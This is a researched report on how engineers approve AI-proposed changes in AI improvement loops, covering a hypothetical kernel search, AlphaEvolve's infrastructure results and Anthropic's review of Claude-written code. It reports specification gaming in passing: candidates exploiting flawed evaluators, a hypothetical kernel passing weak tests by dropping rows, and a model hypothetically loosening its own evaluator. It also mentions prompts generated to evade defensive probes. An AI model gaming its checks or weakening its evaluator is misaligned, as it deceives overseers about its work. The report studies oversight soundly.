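# Human approval of AI-proposed changes in AI self-improvement loops

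## Where people stand in an AI improvement loop

An AI improvement loop is a repeated process for changing an AI system. In each round, a person or a program proposes a change, a test scores it, and a person or a rule accepts or rejects it. The next round starts with the changed system. AI companies now run such loops with an AI proposing the changes, which may affect the code that trains a later model, the chips that model runs on, or the training run itself. In many of these loops, an engineer must approve a change before it takes effect. This is the approval step, which some papers call a human gate.

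Interest in these loops stems from an older idea, recursive self-improvement, in which improving an AI system also makes it better at producing further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a capable enough machine might be the last invention people need to make. People disagree about whether the term still applies when an engineer approves the changes, partly because they define it differently.

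The core of a loop is simple enough to write as a formula. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, split one round into three functions. P takes the current system, A, and produces a candidate for its successor. F attaches feedback to the candidate, such as a test result. R looks at both and determines what the system will be in round t + 1:

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

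They treat the source of the feedback, which belongs to F, and the criterion for acceptance, which belongs to R, as separate design choices. A test can therefore supply the score while either a person or a rule such as "keep whatever runs faster" decides whether to accept the change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and its definition leaves open whether a person does any of the four. Both descriptions start after somebody has chosen a goal, so the example that follows adds the missing steps to make it easier to see where people come in.

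### One kernel, once round the loop

A hypothetical company trains a language model in a run of fifty days. Much of that time is spent running kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that each perform one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. *Kernel Foundry* (2026) describes a kernel as a function that many threads execute in parallel on a graphics processor, with a speed that depends heavily on details such as memory layout. A few such operations dominate the running time of language models, and Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, write that kernel quality often matters more to a system's speed and cost than the hardware's peak performance. Good kernels take expert work, much of which has to be redone for the next generation of chips. At this company, one kernel accounts for a tenth of the run, or five days.

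The head of training sets the goal of making a kernel run faster on the chips the company already owns, without changing the kernel's results. If she had asked for lower power consumption or a training method that needs fewer multiplications, the loop would have searched for different changes.

An engineer writes the evaluator, which here is a script. It runs each candidate kernel on 200 pairs of matrices, compares the answers with those of a slow but trusted version, rejects any candidate whose answers differ too much, and times the rest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "evaluator" for any mechanism that produces a quality signal for a candidate, with examples ranging from a formal proof checker to a human rater.

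Now a language model proposes the changes. It receives the goal in words, the current kernel and the scores of earlier attempts, and writes new versions, starting from the better ones so far. (AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, searches in much the same way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a language model that "mutates" the better programs and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, that grades the results.) Over a weekend, the model writes 500 candidates and the evaluator scores them all. Of these, 310 fail to compile or give wrong answers, 189 are correct but no faster, and one is correct and runs in 8 milliseconds, compared with 10 for the old kernel.

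The surviving candidate goes to an engineer as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, a separate line of work, into another. Merging a change adds it to the shared codebase. Someone other than the author examines the code first, a step called code review. Google's book on its own engineering practice reports that essentially every change there is reviewed before it is merged. The engineer reads the altered lines, checks the evaluator's results and approves. Approving is a separate step from merging, though the two are often one click apart. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* describes an auto-merge setting under which the software merges a change automatically once it meets all the requirements.

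A merged kernel saves no time until someone deploys it in a training run. The five days then shrink to four, and the run takes 49 days instead of 50. For comparison, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a 23% speedup of one kernel cut its Gemini model's training time by 1%.

In the next round, the newly trained model takes over proposing kernels, which closes the loop in one sense. But the faster kernel computes the same products as the old one, so it does not in itself make the new model any better at writing kernels. It frees a day of computing, which the company may or may not spend on making the model more capable. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a process can keep producing better systems while its update strategy stays fixed, and that such gains alone do not establish that its ability to improve has grown. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports the same pattern across the literature,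 where the procedure that produces improvements is "almost always a fixed program".

### What an approver can and cannot change

A person could stand at any point in this loop, and where people stand varies considerably across documented loops. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) watched 11 mathematicians run more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each user supplied a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve could not modify. Nobody approved anything during an experiment. A run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, many thousands of lines long, and the designers saw little value in showing them all to a person.

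The human work was substantial, and it took place outside the search itself. Experts who tried the system before the study spent months learning how to pose problems to it. One problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. Asking the system directly for the best arrangement worked less well than asking for a time-limited search program that improved the arrangement and the search method together. People also had to catch candidates that raised the score without solving the problem, for instance by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluation function mishandled.

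In a second case, people were involved at nearly every point in the loop. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents for 34 days on a public competition to predict how human cells respond when experimenters suppress particular genes. The competition's official grader accepted only two submissions a day, so the agents did most of their testing on a local imitation of it. One researcher steered the work by chat and, with the system's developers, also edited the system.

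At first the researcher had to approve each submission. The campaign then went a week without a new best score and obtained only one official result, because the agents held candidates back until one looked clearly better. Approval unusually came before official evaluation, so the candidates held back produced no official scores for the loop to learn from. The researcher's most valuable contribution that month was separate from approval: noticing that one of the grader's six metrics had stayed at zero in every entry. The resulting change to local scoring led to the campaign's largest single gain, 0.0448 on a score that rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342 overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpreting official results helped more than proposing methods. This is one campaign with no control group, and the same researcher did both the approving and the interpreting, so it doesn't establish how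 useful approval is in general.

At the imaginary company, the engineer with the pull request receives a finished candidate and a score. She can refuse it or ask for revisions, but she can't choose one of the 499 versions that the evaluator discarded, because she never sees them. Her decision on this kernel also doesn't redirect the search towards lower power consumption. Ordinary review practice narrows her job further. Google requires a check that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it, approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, and a style check; one person usually covers all three. Its reviewers are expected to defer to the author's approach and to approve a change that improves the codebase even if it isn't perfect. An owner may well ask whether the team has the expertise to maintain the new code, but someone else decides, at an earlier point,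 whether kernel speed is the right goal.

Of the three, only the approver has the actual change in front of her. Suppose the evaluator's 200 test cases use only matrices whose sides are multiples of 64, and the winning candidate is faster because it drops the code that handles leftover rows. The script would score the kernel as correct and faster. The engineer who wrote the script did not foresee the trick, and the head of training has no reason to look for it, but an approver who reads the altered lines carefully might spot it.

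*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks AI agents by the role left to the user, from operator (least autonomous) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (most autonomous). At the approver level, the agent works alone and turns to the user only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent. At the observer level, the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver level.

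### Two ways to sort the loops

A survey by Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026, covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It sorts improvement loops by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. It divides validation into three classes. In a human-in-the-loop process, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop process, a test or a learned judge provides the improvement signal automatically, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

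The kernel project could take any of these forms with the same model and script. An engineer might review every proposed kernel. The software might instead merge every kernel that passes, and a person would look over the accumulated results before the next training run. Or the software might both merge the kernels and start the run.

Chen and colleagues judge that nearly all of the papers they surveyed belong to the human-on-the-loop class and that closed loops are sparse. They give no count for each class, and a single annotator sorted the papers by topic. The sample is also mostly recent, with 74% of the papers dating from 2026. A more serious limit here is that the survey covers published research, and Chen and colleagues say that practice inside the leading AI companies is visible only through what those companies choose to publish. The finding describes what researchers study and may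 be a poor guide to how companies run their own loops.

*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, is an example of the middle class. It reviews past conversations, traces errors to their causes and retrains the model automatically, but a new version reaches customers only after it passes evaluation and deployment gates.

The kernel project as first told is harder to classify. An engineer reviewed the one pull request, which suggests a person in the loop. But an automatic signal had already eliminated 499 candidates that no one read, and the engineer relied on the same signal for the timing of the last one, which suggests a person on the loop. The classification depends on whether "each change" means each candidate or each pull request. The acceptance rate has the same weakness. It is the share of proposals reaching the approver that the approver accepts, so here it is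 100%, although only one of the 500 candidates survived.

Chen and colleagues' other distinction, which they call the survey's central cut, is whether the evaluator stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed evaluator outside it. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. The kernel loop is bounded as long as the model cannot change the script. If the model could make the script more tolerant of wrong answers, or make it score something other than speed, the loop would start to become open-ended.

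The two distinctions line up in the survey, which puts bounded work in the human-on-the-loop class and open-ended improvement among the closed loops, but a loop could be both closed and bounded. For example, a company could let software merge every faster kernel without review while keeping the script out of the model's reach. The cell-prediction campaign mixed the categories in another way. Its agents repeatedly rebuilt their local evaluator, whose correlation with the official score rose from 0.24 to about 0.8, but they could not control the official grader, and a researcher steered the work throughout.

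Neither distinction accounts for the head of training, who decided that kernel speed was worth a weekend of computing. Chen and colleagues state that their classification takes the objective as given, so it leaves out whoever chose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that claims about autonomous recursive self-improvement should specify the "degree and location" of human involvement, not just whether there is any. An approval step shows where a person is involved, but it shows little about how much, and nothing about who chose the goal or wrote the test. The need for an engineer's approval therefore may not settle whether the process is engineering with AI assistance or an AI system improving itself.

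## What engineers accepted from AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a real case of engineers approving changes that an AI proposed to the systems behind later AI models. In *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe four pieces of infrastructure work: a rule used in training Gemini, a scheduling rule for data centres, a change to a chip circuit and a faster attention kernel. They explain fairly fully what the software was optimising, but say less about what people did before accepting the result. They also built the system, and nearly everything public about these four results comes from them or their employer.

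### How a search runs

An engineer first writes the evaluator, which may give each candidate several scores. The engineer also supplies a complete starting program and uses special comments to mark the only blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting code can be as crude as one-line functions that return a constant. The engineer may also add equations, research papers or advice about the problem.

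The software then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others to serve as examples.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and the instructions into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the parent's code and a replacement for it.
4. The software applies the edits to the parent, which produces a new program.
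5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
6. The new program goes into the database with its scores and may become a parent in its turn.

In the 2025 system, two models shared the third step. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many candidates quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its models, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so engineers can use around 100 hours of computing to score a single candidate. They can also order the tests by difficulty, so that a program that fails an easy test never reaches a hard one. They can have a separate language model grade qualities that are difficult to express in code, such as simplicity.

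Within a run, the database accepts or rejects programs. It can keep a program with a middling score as a parent for new ones, because a search that always builds on its current best program can get stuck. Its method borrows from two older techniques in evolutionary computing. One keeps the best example of each of several kinds of program, and the other lets partly separate populations develop side by side.

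As in the mathematicians' experiments, no person takes part in those choices. In Sequoia Capital's interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said that the team had not used a human in the loop for AlphaEvolve and that most of its evaluators were programs. Approval comes after the search, when engineers decide what to do with the winning program.

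### A tiling rule for training Gemini

Gemini's training relies on a kernel that multiplies large matrices. The kernel divides each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles, and the right tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. Engineers used to choose the size either by running an automatic search, which interrupted research because every new shape needed another search, or by writing a general rule by hand, which took deep knowledge of the kernel and the hardware.

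AlphaEvolve searched for a better general rule. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and lower times scored better. The team automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's actual users, scored candidates on half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the winning rule worked on new shapes. The winning rule beat the one Google's experts had written. As noted earlier, it sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google put the rule into production.

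An approver had less to worry about here than with the imaginary kernel that dropped its leftover rows. The tiling rule decides how to divide the work and doesn't change the multiplication, so a poor rule can slow the kernel but can't make its answers wrong. Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel's correctness as "maintained by construction". The engineers secured it before the search began by choosing which code AlphaEvolve could edit. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same kind of choice for encryption kernels, where the starting program has to let the search edit enough code to make optimising worthwhile without letting it weaken the encryption.

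The obvious reason to accept the rule is its measured speed, but it also saves labour. Because a single rule works across shapes, model developers don't have to repeat the searches. Novikov and colleagues also report that optimising the kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind's May 2025 announcement gives the earlier time as weeks.

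There is little record of the approval itself. Novikov and colleagues thank five people, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, for "reviewing this work", which could mean reading the code, checking the measurements or commenting on the write-up. They don't publish the rule or the number of candidates, and they don't mention whether engineers rejected any earlier winning candidate.

### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

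Borg is the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processors sit idle can't accept more jobs, and its idle processors are then "stranded". Borg limits this waste with a short function that gives each available machine a priority score for each waiting job. An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the function then in use and found a better one, which Novikov and colleagues publish in full:

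score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each on machine A, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory on machine B, the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. Borg ranks A above B because A has the higher score. Putting the job on B would use up processors much faster than memory and might leave memory stranded.

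The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that ran on historical records of their workloads and capacity. The team tested the winning function on more recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the one in production, and introduced it across the fleet. Measurements after the change agreed with the simulator. The function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. As with the tiling rule, the engineers had limited the possible damage in advance. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad function would waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

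Engineers accepted the rule largely because they could read it, as several accounts say. Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place the jobs. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Kohli described the same preference from the engineers' side, saying that if a neural network places the jobs and something breaks, nobody knows how to debug it.

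But the readable code also performed better than the neural network, so the Borg case can't support the claim, in the published summary of Kohli's interview, that engineers prefer interpretable code even when it performs slightly worse. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for the neural network, so the size of the difference is unknown. Readability is also a limited basis for approval. An engineer can see from the formula that it rewards balanced use of a machine, but not that it will recover 0.7% of the fleet. Engineers needed the simulator and later measurements to establish that.

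### A circuit and an attention kernel

Correctness was less certain in the other two projects, because AlphaEvolve was changing the thing that did the computing. In one, engineers asked it to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices, without changing what the circuit did. They had already heavily optimised the circuit, which was written in the hardware description language Verilog, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

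Any such proposal had to pass verification, and TPU designers confirmed that this one was correct. Novikov and colleagues thank four people by name for "verifying and validating the results", which is the most specific record of human checking in the white paper. They also suggest that presenting the proposal in Verilog, the language hardware engineers already use, fostered trust. Google then integrated the rewrite into the design of an upcoming TPU.

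The white paper adds that synthesis tools, the software that turns a hardware description into logic gates later in the design process, independently found the same improvement. If those tools would have removed the bits anyway, the finished chip may have gained little or nothing from AlphaEvolve's version. Google DeepMind's announcement reports the rewrite but doesn't mention that the tools also found the improvement. Novikov and colleagues fairly present the result as a demonstration that AlphaEvolve can find such savings early in the process, but they publish no figure for area or power. The designers' approval is good evidence that the rewrite was safe, but much weaker evidence that it improved the chip.

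The fourth project concerned FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention, the core computation in the transformer networks behind language models. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated for one heavily used model. The code was in an intermediate form meant for debugging, which developers don't normally edit. During the search, the evaluator compared every modified version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which random tests can't guarantee because they can miss a rare input that breaks a program.

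The kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs ran 15% faster. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the kernel's speedup as "up to 32.5%". The experts accepted the code as correct, but neither account explains how they ruled out every possible error, whether by formal proof or by careful reading. Neither account says whether this particular code went into production. Novikov and colleagues describe the potential to build such optimisations into compilers, and the announcement mentions future savings. The code would not have shortened Gemini's training, because the project concerned inference, the running of a model after training.

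### How much came back to Gemini

Of the four results, only the tiling rule has a published effect on the training of a later Gemini. The two published percentages are enough for a rough calculation of how much that kernel mattered, which Novikov and colleagues do not make themselves. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If f is the share of training time that the kernel used before the change, then:

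f × 0.187 = 0.01

f ≈ 0.053

The kernel used an estimated 5.3% of training time, roughly half the share of the kernel at the imaginary company. The 1% saving could have been rounded from any figure between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the kernel's share could be between about 2.7% and 8%. If "23% speedup" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the central estimate drops to 4.3%.

Even if the kernel had taken no time, training would have been only about 5.3% shorter. Each further speedup of the same size would save less, because the kernel's share of the run shrinks. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and AlphaEvolve would have to find most of them in other parts of the system.

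Engineers had good reason to accept a 1% saving, which can be worth a lot of money. It is a small step in self-improvement, though, and like the day saved at the imaginary company, it helps the next model only if Google uses the saving to develop it. The 0.7% that the Borg rule recovers is even harder to trace to Gemini because it is spread over all of Google's computing.

Novikov and colleagues call the tiling rule a novel instance in which Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, "optimizes its own training process". They describe the gains as moderate and say the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes "on the order of months". The kernel search took only days, so most of those months must go to other steps. The white paper doesn't break them down into human review, deployment and training the next model, so the figure doesn't show how much approval slowed the loop.

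The loop closes only if a better Gemini also makes a better AlphaEvolve. There is some evidence that it does, since AlphaEvolve did worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices when it used a single small model instead of the full mix. But nobody has published a measurement of whether the 1% saving led to a stronger Gemini, and whether that led to a stronger AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route as a natural next step, which is to train the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current one, so that the new model could do unaided some of what now takes a long search. This was only a proposal in the 2025 paper.

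### Routine use by 2026

A year later, the chip work had expanded well beyond one rewrite. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs and a core component of Google's infrastructure. It reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's cache, its small store of fast memory, where earlier work had taken people months. In the same update, Jeff Dean says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of the next TPUs.

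Dean's description fits poorly with the reasons Novikov and colleagues gave for trusting the earlier results. The Borg rule appealed to engineers because they could follow it, and the 2025 circuit change simply removed bits. A counterintuitive circuit can still be safe to accept, because verification tests whether it computes the right thing, regardless of whether a designer finds it natural. Approving such a circuit would depend more on verification and less on the approver's understanding of the design. It is unclear whether that happened here, because Google DeepMind doesn't identify the circuit or say who checked it, how much area or power it saved, or how many other proposals the chip designers refused.

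Outside Google, people still set up the search and decide what to do with its results. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the system's general release in July. Customers supply the starting program and the evaluator, as Google's engineers did, and deploying the result is a separate, final step. An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. Its search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and found rewrites that, in the company's words, "no engineer would have tried". These are customers' statements in a product announcement, so they are unlikely to include failures, and they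 don't mention how often reviewers rejected a change.

### The work around a single run

Soon after the white paper came out, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, complained about such gaps in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025). He found the infrastructure gains impressive but could not assess them in depth, partly because Google had published too little. He asked how much human time and computing each result took and how many attempts were made with different settings, and he wanted the same figures for the failures. He also pointed out that finding good values for AlphaEvolve's many settings may take an unknown amount of experience and experiment.

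The missing numbers matter for judging the human contribution. The published account would look the same whether engineers had run one search on the tiling problem and deployed the winner, or had run forty, adjusted the evaluator after each one and discarded 39 winners. In the first case, they would have had little part in choosing the rule after setting up the problem, while in the second they would have shaped the result far more.

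Davis also objected to calling AlphaEvolve an agent. In his view, an agent acts, as even a thermostat does when it switches on the furnace, and AlphaEvolve is no more an agent than a desk calculator. This fairly describes the last step of the four Google projects, in which AlphaEvolve returned code and people decided whether to use it, but it doesn't settle how much credit the system deserves for the code.

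*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a study from inside Google DeepMind, has since answered some of Davis's questions for one application. The researchers were developing probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They designed most of the probes themselves, but they also gave AlphaEvolve a standard design, called an attention probe, and had it search for better ones. The evaluator trained each candidate and scored it on a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. A single large run scored about 2,500 designs.

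The researchers picked two of these 2,500 designs for closer comparison, one from fairly early in the run and one from the very end. Both were among the far fewer designs that had set a new best score during the run, so the evaluator had already narrowed the choice. On the final tests, the weighted error was 3.53% for the original attention probe, 2.87% for the early pick and 2.53% for the late one. The researchers estimate that the run closed about half the gap between the original probe's performance and the best possible. Both picks base the score on the single most suspicious word or fragment in a long text, whereas the attention probe takes a weighted average. The researchers had also found this idea useful in their own designs.

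Much of the human work went into the evaluator. Kramár and colleagues describe a typical project in which they built a test environment, tried a small run, looked at measurements that AlphaEvolve was not optimising, worked out why those lagged behind, and then tried a larger run. Some designs scored well because of a favourable random starting point, which the researchers believe partly explains a large early improvement in the larger run. They reduced this effect by training each candidate several times. The best designs also gained less on the final tests than their search scores had suggested.

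The researchers found a different failure when they used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that would evade the defences. Some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a successful attack. The researchers changed the scoring so that a missing reply counted as a failed attack. They found such surprises common, and they advise expecting several rounds of repair to the environment before trusting a long run.

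The late programs were also harder to read. Their comments referred to ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy suggestions. The final design contained complicated mechanisms that the early one lacked.

For most of their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe they had designed themselves. Its test error was 2.64%, slightly worse than the 2.53% of AlphaEvolve's late design, but the difference was well within the noise. When they resampled their training runs to compare the two, their own probe did better 51% of the time. They don't explain why they preferred it. The study's findings informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini, but the researchers don't say that either of AlphaEvolve's designs was among them.

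## How AI-written code is reviewed and merged at AI companies

AlphaEvolve's users start with a problem that has a numerical score and end with a few finished programs to consider. Most of the code behind an AI model instead arrives as a stream of ordinary changes to training software, data pipelines and internal tools. Usually no single score shows which version of a change is best, so more depends on whoever reviews it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on how much of this code Claude writes and a partial account of how its engineers review it. Most of the figures are the company's own, though an outside group, METR, assessed the overall effect on Anthropic's research in November 2026.

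### From a task to a merge

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how close the company is to an AI system that could design its own successor, describes one task almost from start to finish. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two to three days.

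The engineer chose the task, and Claude made nearly all the other decisions. Anthropic presents this as typical of its engineering, where people set the goal but no longer need to specify how to reach it. It still considers Claude far behind its staff at judging which goals are worth pursuing.

The first human approval also now comes later in the process. Early chatbots produced snippets that an engineer copied into a text editor, so the engineer accepted each piece of code before it ran. In 2025 Claude began to run code itself. It can now write, test and rewrite code many times before an engineer looks at it, and it can hand parts of the job to other agents.

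Anthropic gives every model it releases the same exercise, which shows this cycle on a small scale. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and is asked for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

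After Claude finishes a change, an automated reviewer, also Claude, checks it for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. The engineer directs the work and reviews the result. Anthropic doesn't say in its essay whether a person must approve every change or only some, or what it expects a human reviewer to check, and it gives no acceptance rate.

### How much of the code is Claude's

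As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other software rather than written by people. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Some of the apparent rise since May could come from a different way of counting, since a contribution may not be the same as a line merged into production.

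The share of merged code written by Claude provides very little information about human approval. It excludes rejected code, so it could be the same whether engineers merged nearly everything Claude proposed or rejected nine proposals in ten. It also counts a line as Claude's whether an engineer specified the design in detail or asked only for a result.

Anthropic also measures how much code each engineer merges, which stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026, as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding, but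 Claude might still use more lines than a person would for the same job.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as the older code, and used several standard economic models to combine coding with the rest of a researcher's job. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the code is as concise as before. If Claude takes twice as many lines as a person for the same task, eight times the code is only four times the work.

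Employees' own estimates are in the same range. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic expects that the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

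According to the October filing, the code contributed daily per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If this figure measures the same thing as the eightfold one, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. A productivity gain that large is hard to believe, so the figure is more useful as a rough guide to how much code there is to review.

### More code than people can read

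An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need four hours to read eight times as much code at the same pace, and more than 22 hours to read 45 times as much. Unless much of the new code never comes up for review, people at Anthropic must now be reading far faster than they did or leaving much of it unread.

In one project in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Over 22 eight-hour working days, 800 fixes come to about 36 a day, or one every 13 minutes. Anthropic doesn't say who read them. Many may have been near-identical, in which case an engineer could have safely approved them in batches by judging the type of fix and relying on tests to check each instance.

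Anthropic says human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as the amount of code has grown. It cites Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall speed. It also expects the pressure on review to increase. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code, which was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025, is now about as good. Anthropic predicts that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it.

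The automated reviewer partly addresses the bottleneck. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users if it had reviewed every change. These bugs had got past the company's existing safeguards, so the reviewer would have caught bugs that people and tests missed, which is a strong reason to add one.

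The result is much weaker support for letting the reviewer replace a person, because the reviewer would have missed two thirds of the bugs. Anthropic also doesn't report how often it raises false alarms, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. The test covered only failures serious enough to cause an incident on a public service. A mistake in training code can leave a later model slightly worse without crashing anything, and nobody would log an incident. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code. Claude may be worse at spotting mistakes in code that Claude wrote, and this test can't show whether it is.

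The team that develops Claude Code appears to rely on such review more than most, judging by its own October 2026 account, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) summarises. Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The team acknowledges that its process still lacks one control.

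The remark about mental models is less surprising given that few people could hold any large codebase in their heads. Google's system of approval by code owners works without anyone understanding the whole codebase. It matters more whether someone on the Claude Code team still understands each part well enough to notice a bad change to it. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

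A person is unlikely to have read the code fifty times in one night, so most of the fifty rounds were probably between Claude and an automated reviewer. An engineer who opened that pull request in the morning would have seen the final version after fifty revisions, much like the engineer at the imaginary company who saw one kernel out of 500. She could still refuse it, but other software had already raised the objections and judged the answers, and she would have to read the history to know what they were.

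### Who leads the research

AI can write most of the code without directing the work, and Anthropic has tried to measure separately how much of the work AI directs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

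IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, explains how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy whose narrowest level has 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise, which is one level below full autonomy. Claude was fully autonomous in none of the work measured, but was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

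By Anthropic's figures, Claude wrote most of the code while people still led or shared the lead in about three quarters of the research and development. The 26% figure is uncertain because one Claude model graded another's share of the work. The records may also favour the AI, because an agent leaves a full log of what it did, while a researcher can abandon an idea without leaving any record. Even so, if Anthropic used the same method throughout, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for grading error alone to explain.

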